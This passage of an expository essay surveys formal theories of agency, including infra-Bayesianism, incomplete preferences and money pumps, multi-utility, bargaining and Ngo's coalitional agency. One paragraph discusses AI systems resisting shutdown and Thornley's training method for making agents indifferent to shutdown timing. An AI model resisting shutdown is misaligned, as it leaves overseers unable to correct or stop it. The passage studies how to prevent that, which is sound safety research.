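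In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same answer as an evidential agent that is certain of the predictor's accuracy. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later post in Gelb's series, works through cases where the two differ. It also replaces the infinite reward with a rule that if an action contradicts the prediction, that branch of the world loses its probability, as a logical contradiction would.

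In one case, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who can predict whether the owner will pay sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. An evidential agent pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. But a policy of paying loses $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for refusing. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, as a causal agent would.

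In another case, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent gets $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Causal and evidential agents both refuse once they see heads. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, because the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Someone who thinks agents should judge an action by what it can still achieve will count this as a mistake, so the case supports the theory only for people who already prefer to judge policies rather than single actions.

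These solutions also require the agent to have the right problem among its hypotheses. The post considers agents that face a problem many times, and its general theorem applies only under a certain condition. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple infra-Bayesian program on Newcomb's problem, but the program was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. With $1 in the clear box and $10 in the other, it correctly switched to taking one box when the accuracy rose above 55%.

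The connection with embedded agents is closer. An agent that is part of its world might still have a true partial hypothesis about it. The agent can also leave open whether others can read or bias its source of random numbers, whereas standard game theory assumes they can't. Two players who learn about each other no longer need to have the other's exact strategy among their hypotheses, as they did in Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Kosoy has also developed a version for agents without a fixed boundary between themselves and the physical world, which she explains in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

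### Pessimism, traps and computing time

Aryal and colleagues also measured how much reward an agent loses by being pessimistic. Each agent chose between two arms, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. In risky worlds, the first arm also had a chance of losing the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent did not.

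When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent that knew this probability both had a median regret of 9.6 if they always took the option that looked best. A Bayesian agent that thought only 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of 609.6. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right probability. The experiment shows what the infra-Bayesian agent gains and loses by guarding against one specific danger. It doesn't show how it would cope with a danger missing from its hypotheses, because the experimenters had included both kinds of world in them.

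Pessimism can also prevent learning. In another of their tests, the first arm's chance of paying could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 in each round, and the second's anything from 0.4 to 0.8. The agent always chose the second arm, and would do so even if the first had paid more often for a thousand rounds, because an adversary might be luring it in. To learn from such a record, the agent would need a more specific hypothesis, such as one in which the chances stay the same every round. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

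A critic of infra-Bayesianism has argued that its hypotheses would have to be almost as detailed as Bayesian ones to be useful. Kosoy replies that an agent only needs some partial hypothesis that is true and informative. Neither claim has a proof, and which is right probably depends on how much of the world's behaviour follows from regularities that an agent has the resources to represent.

Irreversible mistakes are another problem. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward and the other kills the agent, and the agent has one hypothesis for each arrangement. No policy does well under both, and the agent can't learn which is true without risking its life. In a bandit problem, the agent gets the same choice again in the next round, so the guarantees for bandits don't cover this case. A Bayesian agent faces the same difficulty but can at least compare the doors by probability, while an agent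 that considers only worst cases may find them equally bad.

The computational results are also mixed. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm works when the set of outcomes is a ball, but not when it is a simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. The problem is then NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. This case matters because a simplex is the natural way to represent a finite list of outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy for someone who knows the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

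### Wyeth's change of view

The argument about realisability has persuaded at least one prominent sceptic of the successor view. In a separate debate with Ngo, Wyeth defended belief in a single probability distribution as the core of rational agency. He later added that he had come to think Bayesianism leaves part of intelligence unexplained, and that agent foundations might do better to start from something else. He credited conversations with Ngo and Demski, and said Kosoy and Appel argue fairly convincingly that realisability may never hold for agents embedded in our universe. He also came to think that no one can build a universal mixture of hypotheses under a limit on running time.

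He still supports Bayesian methods where people can write down a reasonable class of hypotheses that contains the truth. In other cases, he now regards Bayesian learning as one of several ways to combine expert advice, and sees advantages in methods that let experts stay silent on some questions, with logical induction as an extreme case. He agrees with Ngo that the anomaly is serious, but did not accept Ngo's alternative, which builds agents out of cooperating parts. In *We are confused about agency*, he says that Kosoy and Appel are tackling the confusion about agency as a whole, and thinks they should continue. He has objected to their theory's focus on worst cases, though he says he doesn't know the theory well enough to judge it.

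### The five tests

Infra-Bayesianism passes the limit test because its agent maximises expected utility when each set contains a single distribution, since the worst case is then the only case. Aryal and colleagues confirmed in four bandit problems that their program behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when given such sets. Kosoy and Pathak's problems include a standard type of bandit as a special case.

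Infra-Bayesianism is also the strongest candidate so far for passing the shared-repair test. Its sets of distributions and worst-case evaluation help with false hypotheses, Ellsberg's choices, predictors and agents that model one another. Its weak point is Nirvana, which looks like a new assumption made for predictors alone. Appel thinks Nirvana began as a "weird hack" but now follows from the most elegant form of the mathematics. Even if he is right, false hypotheses, predictors and embeddedness are closely related, because all three involve a world too complex for the agent to model. The theory does not by itself explain how long an agent should think.

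The evidence from the agreement test is encouraging but not independent. Gilboa and Schmeidler started from preferences and Appel and Kosoy from learning, and both pairs arrived at worst cases over sets of distributions, but Appel and Kosoy knew the earlier work and built on it. Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI is more informative because it also led to sets of distributions, through programs that stop producing output.

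The theory's learning rates are fairly robust, because regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ is possible for a broad class of hypotheses. Its computational results are fragile, as the change from a ball to a simplex shows. The agent's behaviour also depends on which distributions its designer puts in each set.

Ellsberg's choices give Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule little support on the prediction test, because Gilboa and Schmeidler already knew about those choices when they devised it. The rule has other consequences that experimenters could check, such as a preference for tossing a coin between a bet on black and a bet on yellow. Aryal and colleagues tested only programs they had built to follow the theory, so their results can't show whether any other agent follows it.

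## Preferences that leave some options unranked

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes a preferential gap from indifference with the example of a woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither to the other. She prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but she still doesn't prefer it to the album. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, as most people are between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either one would make her prefer it to the other.

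Here A is the egg, A-plus is the egg with the dollar, and B is the album. No single utility function fits her preferences. If unranked options had equal utilities, A and A-plus would both have the same utility as B, and so the same utility as each other, yet she prefers A-plus to A. By leaving options unranked, she violates the completeness axiom. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that orthodox theory gives such people no advice and treats them as irrational, although incomplete preferences are very common in ordinary life. If her preferences are rational, then rational agents don't have to obey all of EU theory's axioms.

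### From A-plus to B to A

The usual case against preferences that leave some options unranked is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A-plus, which is A with a dollar added, to A, but doesn't rank B against either. The agent holds A-plus, and a trader offers to swap it for B and then to swap B for A. The agent may accept both swaps, because it doesn't prefer A-plus to B or B to A. It then has A without the dollar, although it knew about both offers in advance and could have kept A-plus. Its strategy was dominated, meaning that another available strategy was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

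But the agent has no preference for making either swap. An agent with cyclical preferences makes each trade because it prefers what it gets, while this one trades arbitrarily. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A-plus for B, it then can't trade B for A, so it keeps B.

Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent would turn down X for a later choice between Y and Z only if at least one of them is no worse than X. The rule could make the agent act against its preferences only by forbidding Y, because Y is worse than X, and leaving Z, which is worse than Y. But Z would then be worse than X too, so the agent would have kept X.

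### Must an agent that avoids losses maximise expected utility?

AI safety researchers have often argued that advanced AI systems will act like expected utility (EU) maximisers because they won't follow dominated strategies. This argument relies on the claim that, according to certain theorems, agents that don't act like EU maximisers are liable to follow such strategies. Thornley checked the theorems that people cite and found that none of them supports this claim. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to EU maximisation and don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes completeness.

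The argument needs a reason to accept completeness that is separate from the theorems, and the simple money pump doesn't supply one. Some readers objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result deserves the name, but that dispute is about a label and doesn't remove the need for a separate reason.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2023) rejects the argument for other reasons. He finds no exploitation argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a disaster whether the risk is one in ten or one in a trillion. This looks strange, but the agent isn't certain to end up worse off by paying, since the disaster might otherwise have happened.

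He also doubts that advanced AI will avoid every possible money pump. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can give the board cyclic preferences even when each director's preferences are transitive. A money pump does harm only if someone knows about the faulty preferences and is able and willing to exploit them, and perfect preferences do not prevent losses from threats or fraud. Removing every fault also takes effort that designers could spend on other things, such as a better understanding of financial markets. Even if advanced AI did maximise expected utility, knowing this would not be enough to predict its behaviour, because an observer can always redescribe the outcomes so that any behaviour maximises expected utility.

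Bales and Thornley disagree about completeness. Bales suspects, without arguing for it, that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how AI will behave. He thinks the threat of exploitation may push AI systems towards EU maximisation without making them full EU maximisers, and he recommends using several models of them side by side. That recommendation fits the separate-models view, but he makes it because nobody knows much about future AI, which would be true even if a successor theory existed.

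### A pump that forces the agent to pay

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) argues that rationality requires completeness. He accepts that the agent can escape the simple pump, and constructs one that it can't escape. Suppose the agent has the egg and $2, and a dollar or two never settles its choice between the egg and the album. It receives up to four offers.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
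|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg and $1 | Goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg alone | Goes to offer 3 |
| 3 | Album and $1 | Goes to offer 4 |
| 4 | Album alone | Keeps the egg and $2 |

Gustafsson assumes a principle of precaution, under which an agent shouldn't pass up an option if doing so might leave it with something worse and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer.

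- Offer 4: it doesn't rank the album against the egg and $2, so it might do either.
- Offer 3: refusing might leave it with the album alone, which is worse than the album and $1, and couldn't bring anything it prefers. It would accept.
- Offer 2: this is now a choice between the egg alone and the album with $1, so again it might do either.
- Offer 1: refusing might leave it with the egg alone, which is worse than the egg and $1, and couldn't bring anything it prefers. It accepts.

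So the agent pays a dollar for an egg it already had. Thornley's rule prevents this at the last offer. An agent that has refused the album with $1 won't take the album alone, so it would keep the egg and $2. If it knows this, it has no reason to pay at the start.

Gustafsson replies that the album with the dollar is a sunk cost by the last offer, because the agent can no longer get it, and a rational agent considers only the options it still has. The rule doesn't require the agent to act against its preferences, but he sees nothing irrational in breaking the rule, so the need for precaution remains. He adds that his argument assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do, so it should hold even if the agent is certain that it won't take the album alone.

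That last step is hard to accept, because it has an agent paying a dollar to protect itself from a mistake it is sure it won't make. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) takes the middle position that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, one that sticks to its plans, but that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. For predicting or building agents, it is enough that resoluteness is possible. Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, and it holds only if his principles rule out an agent's relying on its own restraint. Transitivity and independence are also at stake, because his money pumps for them assume completeness.

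### Would the agent fill in the gaps?

The agent might do better by completing its preferences, even if nobody can exploit it. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that it would, and illustrates this with two people who share a pizza and have these utilities.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David swap one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but rank neither against anchovy, so pepperoni is their A-plus, mushroom their A and anchovy their B. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

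Both can gain by giving up vetoes in advance. Suppose they expect 10 offers to swap mushroom for anchovy and 20 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability one half. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The net effect is that 10 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and each man's total utility rises by 10. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps like these are unstable, and that agents will make such commitments until no gaps are left.

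The argument has acknowledged weak points. It assumes that John and David look ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade, and that they agree about which offers are likely. It also establishes only a complete ranking of toppings, and getting from that ranking to expected utility requires the other axioms.

Thornley answered that the loss comes from the veto, not the gaps. He proposed a broader rule, under which an agent never makes a series of trades if another available series is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. An agent that knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni will make both swaps without any deal. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't notice what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Wentworth objected that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley replied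 that it can then treat the first swap as a lottery over what may follow. If it has no preference between that lottery and its current pizza, neither choice is dominated.

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives this reply a formal basis by proving that agents following a similar rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain what will happen. He also considers whether such agents would gradually come to behave as if their preferences were complete. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, its destination is predictable, but it is only carrying out an arbitrary choice and hasn't acquired a preference. Petersen proves that, for some agents that can't foresee the decisions ahead, certain options stay unranked however many choices the agents face.

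Wentworth and Lorell's argument works against agents with a crude veto, or for a designer who must fix the behaviour of an agent that can't plan, but it doesn't show that preference gaps are unstable in general. However, Thornley concedes that his agent would be indifferent to completing its preferences, so it has no reason to protect its gaps either.

### Several utility functions that must agree

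The pizza example already contains the formal repair. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that an agent without complete preferences can still have a utility function, but one that works in only one direction. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference. The function therefore hides the gaps. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok recovered them in 2004 by using a set of utility functions $\mathcal{U}$. They proved that if preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, then for some such set the agent finds lottery $P$ at least as good as lottery $Q$ exactly when

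$$\sum_x P(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x Q(x)\,u(x)\quad\text{for every } u \in \mathcal{U}$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of outcome $x$. This theory is known as expected multi-utility.

Suppose that one function gives the egg 10 and the album 5, another gives the egg 5 and the album 10, and each added dollar raises an option's score by 1 on both functions. A-plus, the egg with $1 added, scores higher than A, the egg alone, on both functions (11 against 10 and 6 against 5). But A and A-plus both score above the album on the first function and below it on the second, so the agent ranks neither against the album. The agent prefers the egg once $5 is added, because it then scores 15 against the album's 5 on the first function and ties with it at 10 on the second.

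Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. If an agent with complete preferences were indifferent between early and late shutdown, making either slightly more attractive would lead the agent to prefer it. He would instead train agents to have preferences only between futures with the same shutdown time. An agent that wants paperclips would prefer more of them by any given shutdown time, but no number of paperclips would make it prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one, so it wouldn't use resources to delay shutdown. The training lowers an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing the same shutdown time, and Thornley and his colleagues report that it works on simple learning agents. He also proves that, under further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is.

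### A modest generalisation

Expected multi-utility passes the limit test because, when its set of utility functions has only one member, every pair of options is ranked and the agent is an EU maximiser. But the theory drops only the completeness axiom and keeps the other idealisations. Its agent still knows every logical truth and reasons without using time or effort, so the theory is a generalisation of EU maximisation, not a successor to it.

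On the shared-repair test, the same device extends to uncertain probabilities. Petersen uses a 2017 theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley, in which each member of the set pairs a utility-like function with a probability function. In Ellsberg's urn, requiring all members to agree leaves the bets on red and black unranked against each other, and likewise the other pair of bets. The theory therefore permits the choices that many people make but doesn't predict them, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule does. Bradley's theorem is weak evidence on the agreement test because it belongs to the same tradition as Aumann's.

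Different sets can give the same preferences, since adding an average of two members to a set changes no ranking. But two agents with identical preferences can still act differently. John and David keep whatever they already have because of their veto, while Thornley's rule lets an agent pick at random.

Observers could test the theory's prediction that an agent with a gap always chooses A-plus over A but chooses unpredictably between either of them and B. Ortega and Braun's formula for limited thinking can't produce this pattern from a single utility function with equal starting probabilities. Under that formula, if adding the dollar to A barely changes the odds that the agent chooses it over B, the agent should also often choose A over A-plus. The choices have to come from separate problems, though. If an agent faces a single problem that it knows in advance, can randomise and avoids dominated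 plans, it always picks a plan that is best by some weighted average of its utility functions, and an EU maximiser could have picked the same plan.

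## Agents made of parts that bargain

In 2025, Ngo set out his own candidate for a successor theory, which he calls coalitional agency. On this theory, a sophisticated agent is a coalition of subagents that compete and cooperate, and each subagent may also be a coalition. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described the human mind in similar terms in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Ngo wants one mathematical theory that applies to a person's conflicting desires, the whole person, and the company or country they belong to.

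In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit points out a similar gap. He thinks AI alignment research badly needs a good mathematical account of systems that people can usefully treat as agents on at least two levels, such as a corporation and its staff. EU maximisation does have an account of how agents merge, but Ngo sees that account's results as a clue that the theory is wrong.

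### One cake and two agents

The account comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a group and all its members maximise expected utility, and the group respects its members' unanimous preferences, then the group must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) explains. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors found several valid proofs.

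If a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, its expected utility from a lottery can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a coin to choose between two lotteries averages each member's expected utility, and also the group's. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, is consistent with all such averages.

Ngo applies the theorem to Alice and Bob, who each get utility in proportion to how much cake they have. If they share one cake, Alice gets a fraction $a$ of it, and her utility has weight $w$, the merged agent maximises

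$$w\,a + (1-w)(1-a)$$

If $w$ is above one half, Alice gets the whole cake, and if it is below, Bob does. If $w$ is exactly one half, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and the slightest incentive could make it take everything from one and give it to the other.

Alice and Bob could instead maximise the product of their expected utilities.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum with equal weights | Product |
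|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the cake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bob gets the cake | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A fair coin decides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Cutting the cake in half also scores 0.25, so they need the coin only if they can't cut it. But preferring the coin toss to giving either of them the whole cake violates independence. The plan of giving Alice the cake and the plan of giving Bob the cake both score 0 under the product rule, so they rank equally. By independence, they should still rank equally when each is mixed, half and half, with the plan of giving Alice the cake. The first mixture is still the plan of giving Alice the cake, which scores 0, while the second is the coin toss, which scores 0.25.

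### Is it irrational to want the coin toss?

The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi in 1967, using an example that *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) adapts. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for others should follow, if anything, higher standards of rationality than in their private affairs. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) reports that Amartya Sen didn't accept that a higher standard required following the independence axiom.

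Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, sides with Harsanyi and gives three reasons why the coin toss is attractive. People may find it easier to lose a public coin toss than to be passed over, a coin is an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a favourite. An EU maximiser can accept all three. Peitler therefore asks readers to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret, and doubts that they would still give up independence for the coin toss. He recommends relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utility so that no agreement is worth 0 and their best available outcome is worth 1, and then maximises the sum.

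This rule permits a coin toss between Alice and Bob, but only as a tie-breaker. Suppose that if Alice gets the cake, Bob can have a crumb worth 0.01 to him. Giving Alice the cake then scores 1.01 and giving it to Bob scores 1, so Alice always gets it. Under the product rule, her chance of getting the cake rises only from 50% to 50.5%. Peitler's arbitrator may be right to ignore Bob's complaint, but Bob can foresee the result and refuse to merge. Ngo asks which agreements agents would make and keep, and Peitler's argument about fairness doesn't settle that.

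Some readers thought Ngo had read too much into the cake example. One pointed out that agents whose utility is proportional to cake should welcome gambles. Suppose a budget buys 10 cakes for whichever of two agents turns out to be cheaper to supply, or 6 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Splitting the budget equally gives each agent an average of 4 cakes, while spending it all on the cheaper one gives each an average of 5. If extra cake matters less to an agent that already has some, maximising a weighted sum of their utilities will usually divide the cake. For example, if each agent's utility is the square root of its share, an equal split gives a total utility of 1.41, while giving either agent the whole cake gives 1.

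Another reader pointed out that, in general, two agents who merge should choose a plan such that no other plan is better for one without being worse for the other. If they can randomise, any such plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. They need a coin toss only when several plans tie for the highest sum.

Ngo replied that this works only for idealised bargainers. Alice and Bob each have a reason to lie about how much it takes to supply them with cake, and whoever learns that they will get none has a reason to break the deal. Even if they let each other inspect their goals as they build the merged agent, Alice might first change herself so that she really does get very angry without cake, to get a better deal. If agents could trust one another fully, Harsanyi's formula would serve them well in most cases. So the anomaly is mainly about agents that can't verify each other's goals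 or bind themselves to a plan, and the coin toss is a small part of it.

### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant, one of the researchers behind logical induction, developed the product rule into a general account of preference that he calls geometric rationality. His agent has several utility functions $u_i$ with values from 0 to 1 and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. It ranks each lottery $L$, which gives outcome $x$ a probability of $L(x)$, by

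$$G(L) = \prod_i \Big(\sum_x L(x)\,u_i(x)\Big)^{w_i}$$

This is a weighted geometric average of the expected utilities. When one function has all the weight, the agent is an EU maximiser. With equal weights, $G$ ranks lotteries in the same order as the product of the expected utilities, and it closely resembles the solution to bargaining problems that John Nash proposed in 1950. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) reports Nash's proof that maximising the product is the only rule that meets a short list of requirements. Nash measures each person's utility as the gain over what they would get without a deal. Changing the unit of either person's utility doesn't affect the ranking, which is an advantage over a weighted sum because nobody can compare two people's units directly.

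Garrabrant defends violating independence with a story about a married couple. Alice wants to move to Atlanta, and Bob wants even more strongly to move to Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. For illustration, Atlanta, Boston and California could have utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.4 for Alice and 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for Bob.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
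| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| California if Bob gets the job, otherwise Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| California if Bob gets the job, otherwise Boston | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The couple chooses Boston when Bob has no job in prospect. If he has an 80% chance of a job in California, where he would do very well, they agree on Atlanta as the fallback. This seems to let a trader exploit them by offering Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny once they learn that Bob didn't get the job. Garrabrant answers that they would turn the offer down, because the plan was fair when they made it and they stick to it. They resemble updateless and infra-Bayesian agents in this respect.

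One critic replied that the couple can be an EU maximiser if "Atlanta after missing out on the job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" count as different outcomes. But redescribing outcomes can make almost any preference satisfy the axioms. Another critic argued that Bob should compensate Alice if they end up in Boston. Garrabrant had assumed that efficient compensation was impossible, which seems fair for a decision about where to spend the rest of one's life.

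### Goals as predictions

Ngo's other starting point is active inference, a theory from neuroscience. It builds on predictive coding, which treats the brain as a stack of layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the lowest predicts the signals from the senses. The errors travel back up and change the predictions. Someone looking at a picture of black blotches may see nothing in it until a friend mentions a dog. The expectation of a dog then influences the layers that detect shapes, and the person sees the dog.

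Active inference explains movement in the same way. The brain predicts that an arm will rise, and holds the prediction so firmly that the muscles move to make it true. A goal is a prediction that the agent acts to fulfil instead of revising. Ngo likes active inference because it describes beliefs and goals in the same terms and explains how an agent builds them up, whereas EU maximisation takes both as given.

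In the mathematical version, the agent's goals are a probability distribution $\tilde p$ over outcomes. It chooses the plan $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy,

$$F(\pi) = -\sum_o q(o\mid\pi)\,\ln \tilde p(o) \;-\; I(\pi)$$

where $q(o\mid\pi)$ is the probability it gives to outcome $o$ if it follows the plan, and $I(\pi)$ is how much it expects to learn about the hidden state of the world. If the plans teach it nothing, the agent maximises expected utility, with the logarithm of $\tilde p$ as its utility. Suppose it "predicts" a warm room with a probability of 0.8 and a cold one with 0.2. Their utilities are then −0.22 and −1.61. Turning on a heater that works 90% of the time has an expected utility of −0.36, and leaving it off, with a 40% chance of warmth, has −1.05. So the agent turns it on.

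EU maximisation is thus a special case, but the limit test is easy to pass this way. For any utility function on a finite list of outcomes, one can raise $e$ to the power of each utility, rescale the results to add up to 1, and call them the agent's predictions. A reader of Ngo's proposal complained that all theories of agency are flexible enough to explain anything, and that detailed models in active inference end up formally equivalent to EU maximisation. Another reader noted that a firmly held prediction could equally be an addiction or a bias that the agent would like to lose.

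Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the theory, accepts that nobody could refute its central principle. He compares it to the principle of least action, which physicists don't test directly either; they test particular models built with it. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the principle's generality is no evidence that active inference describes agents well. The evidence has to come from particular models, and the most promising place to look is the term $I(\pi)$. An ordinary EU maximiser values information only if it might improve a later choice, while the agent in this formula will give up some of what it wants in order to learn things it can never use.

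Ngo instead objects that active inference describes an agent's goals as parts of one cooperative system and doesn't explain how they compete. In his view, the biggest obstacle to achieving a goal is often the agent's other goals, so any goal that can learn will also learn to win conflicts with them.

### Markets, auctions and votes

To deal with such conflicts, Ngo looks for procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning that each part does best by following them honestly. The best-known example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. Bargainers usually negotiate over outcomes, but an agent's parts can't foresee many of the decisions they will face, so Ngo has them bargain over the procedures for making those decisions. He proposes a different kind of procedure for each of three tasks.

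- Beliefs: a prediction market combines the parts' forecasts. Active inference averages forecasts according to how confident each part is, so a part can gain influence by exaggerating its confidence. In a market, a part that does so loses money. Logical induction works in a similar way.
- Actions: an auction chooses between plans. A trader can profit by predicting one step of a plan, but carrying out a plan requires control of every step. As in the theory of bounded inductive rationality, a part bids for control and receives the reward that follows, so it has no reason to bid more than it expects to get.
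- Values: the parts vote. Nothing that happens later can show which values were right, so a market has no way to pay out. Ngo favours the random ballot, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord had proposed for moral uncertainty. It picks each part's favourite option with a probability equal to that part's share of the votes.

The random ballot encourages compromise. Suppose two parts have half the votes each, and each values its favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third option at 0.7. If both vote for their favourites, each expects 0.5, but if both switch to the third option, each gets 0.7. Ngo admits that this also rewards parts that start with extreme demands to win concessions. The votes produce a probability distribution over outcomes, which is how active inference represents goals.

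Ngo's main conjecture is that the two routes converge. He expects that EU maximisers bargaining over procedures would in many cases choose something like active inference with markets, auctions and votes added. That would be a success on the agreement test, but nobody has yet shown it. Ngo calls the work vague and tentative, and there is no precise statement to prove. A proof might also be less impressive than it sounds, because the convergence would be partly by design. He added the markets, auctions and votes because they are incentive-compatible, and he expects bargaining EU maximisers to want incentive-compatible procedures.

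The best existing support is Andrew Critch's work on agents that merge despite holding different beliefs. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that Harsanyi's theorem assumes members share the same probabilities and fails if they don't. Critch found that such agents should bet their influence on the questions they disagree about. If two partners with equal influence give rain probabilities of 80% and 20%, their influence after rain should be split 80 to 20. Fixed weights cannot represent this deal. Ngo takes this to suggest that bargainers would end up with something like a prediction market. Critch's result at least shows that Harsanyi's formula is too narrow, even for perfectly honest members.

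### Wyeth's objections

In a debate before the one about paradigms, Wyeth began his answer to Ngo by asking where the division into parts ends. If every agent consists of cooperating agents, it never ends, and if it does end, the definition needs to cover the agents at the bottom. Ngo replied that the simplest parts have jobs so narrow that they can be EU maximisers of a limited kind. A part that picks up cups might get a utility of 1 for holding the cup within a second, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over.

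Wyeth then gave examples of useful agents with no subagents. A basic chess engine searches through possible moves and evaluates positions with a fixed formula. MC-AIXI-CTW, a rough approximation of AIXI, keeps its beliefs separate from its reward signal and still learns many simple games from scratch. Supporters of coalitional agency could redescribe this program as a coalition too, because it averages over many simple predictors, and each gains weight when it is right, much as a trader gains money. But if that makes it a coalition, it is hard to think of a learning system that isn't one, so the theory excludes very little.

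Wyeth's biological example is the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms. Some form the float, others sting prey or digest it, and none can survive alone. He argues that the colony works so well that an observer can predict its behaviour without knowing about the parts, and that strong selection turns any subagents into "gears of a larger machine". He also thinks a coalition of equals is unstable, because its members might pick a leader at random and let it maximise its own utility.

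Ngo answered that choosing a random leader is a very inefficient deal, but this depends on whether the cake can be cut. If it can't, a random leader is as good as any other fair arrangement. If it can, and Alice and Bob have the square-root utilities, a random leader gives each an average utility of 0.5, while an equal split gives each 0.71. Ngo accepted that coalitions can collapse, as countries can fall into dictatorship, but thought that the ones that last tend to overtake the ones that don't. His own random ballot also chooses a leader at random whenever the parts fail to reach a compromise, so it relies heavily on the parts bargaining well.

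Wyeth's last argument was that the best machine learning systems don't look like coalitions. He said that strong game-playing programs aren't ten learners joined together, and he thought mixture-of-experts models weren't worthwhile. Leading language models such as DeepSeek-V3 use the mixture-of-experts design, which counts against his second claim. But their "experts" are sections of a network that a trained router switches on for each piece of text. These sections have no separate goals to bargain over, so the models' success doesn't support Ngo's view either.

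The two men disagreed most clearly about what a coalition is for. Ngo expects agents to need parts that think in different concepts. One part may devise a clever, convoluted plan that another cannot criticise in the plan's own terms but can still recognise as the kind that fails. Forcing both into one set of concepts would lose something, as merging two political parties does. The chess program Stockfish can do without such warnings because it calculates so many lines of play. Ngo thinks coalitions and AIXI-like agents become alike only at this limit of optimality. He thinks AIXI would be a good model only of an agent that planned in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, a level he considers well beyond superintelligence.

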